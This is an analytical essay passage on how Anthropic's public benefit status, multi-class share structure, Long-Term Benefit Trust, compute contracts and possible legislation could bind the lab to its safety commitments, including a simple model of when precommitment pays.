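Anthropic has tried to secure its purpose through its legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty leaves directors a great deal of discretion. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, but the public cannot, although the purpose is supposed to serve them.

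The company has also divided up control by creating five classes of shares, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Who holds power | What they control |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
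| Public shareholders | A share of the remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| Employees | A vote on certain limited matters |
| Google, Amazon and other strategic partners | No vote on general matters |

The founders had no special voting power before the IPO. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the new shares were meant to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. If the founders are sincere, this is a real safeguard, because investors cannot easily replace them with people who would drop a burdensome promise. But the founders can still drop the promise themselves, so the shares are useful only if they use their control well.

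The trust could restrain them. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board, but they have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and one of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A body that picks its own members might preserve its outlook for a long time, or it might drift with no outsider able to correct it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. He also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

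*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, October 2026) noted that the agreement governing the trust was not public. This weakens the trust as a commitment device, because outsiders cannot rely on a restraint if they do not know how the company can remove it. Formal power is also not always enough. For example, OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, but he soon returned as CEO.

Contracts can bind a lab too, though they may make it harder to pause training. Zinner reports that Anthropic had roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. It expected to net about $117 billion from the flotation and a private share sale. That alone would cover the first year's payments, so Anthropic could afford a short pause in training, especially as it could keep selling its existing models. A pause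 of several years would be harder to afford, because payments would continue while rivals released better models.

Would a self-interested lab want to tie its own hands? Let W be what the option to defect is worth to it today. Suppose that giving up the option, in a way that others can check, makes its reputation worth an extra g every year, starting now. Giving it up pays if

g/(1 − δ) > W.

If W is 2 and δ is 0.9, g has to be more than 0.2, so the lab gains by precommitting if doing so raises the value of its reputation by more than a fifth. If δ is 0.5, g has to be more than 1, so the reputation must more than double in value. A lab that expects a decisive prize soon would also have a larger W, so it would need an even greater increase. Labs that expect a long, ordinary commercial future therefore have the strongest selfish reason to bind themselves.

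A law avoids this difficulty because it applies whether or not the lab volunteers. It also survives a change of leaders, and it can bind competitors at the same time, which removes the fear of being the only one to hold back. But legislators can repeal it, and a government that can force a lab to keep its limits can also punish it for having them, as Anthropic found. To convince a sceptic, a precommitment would have to give somebody outside the lab both the power to stop a training run and enough access to know when to use it. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would give the government this kind of power over all the leading labs.
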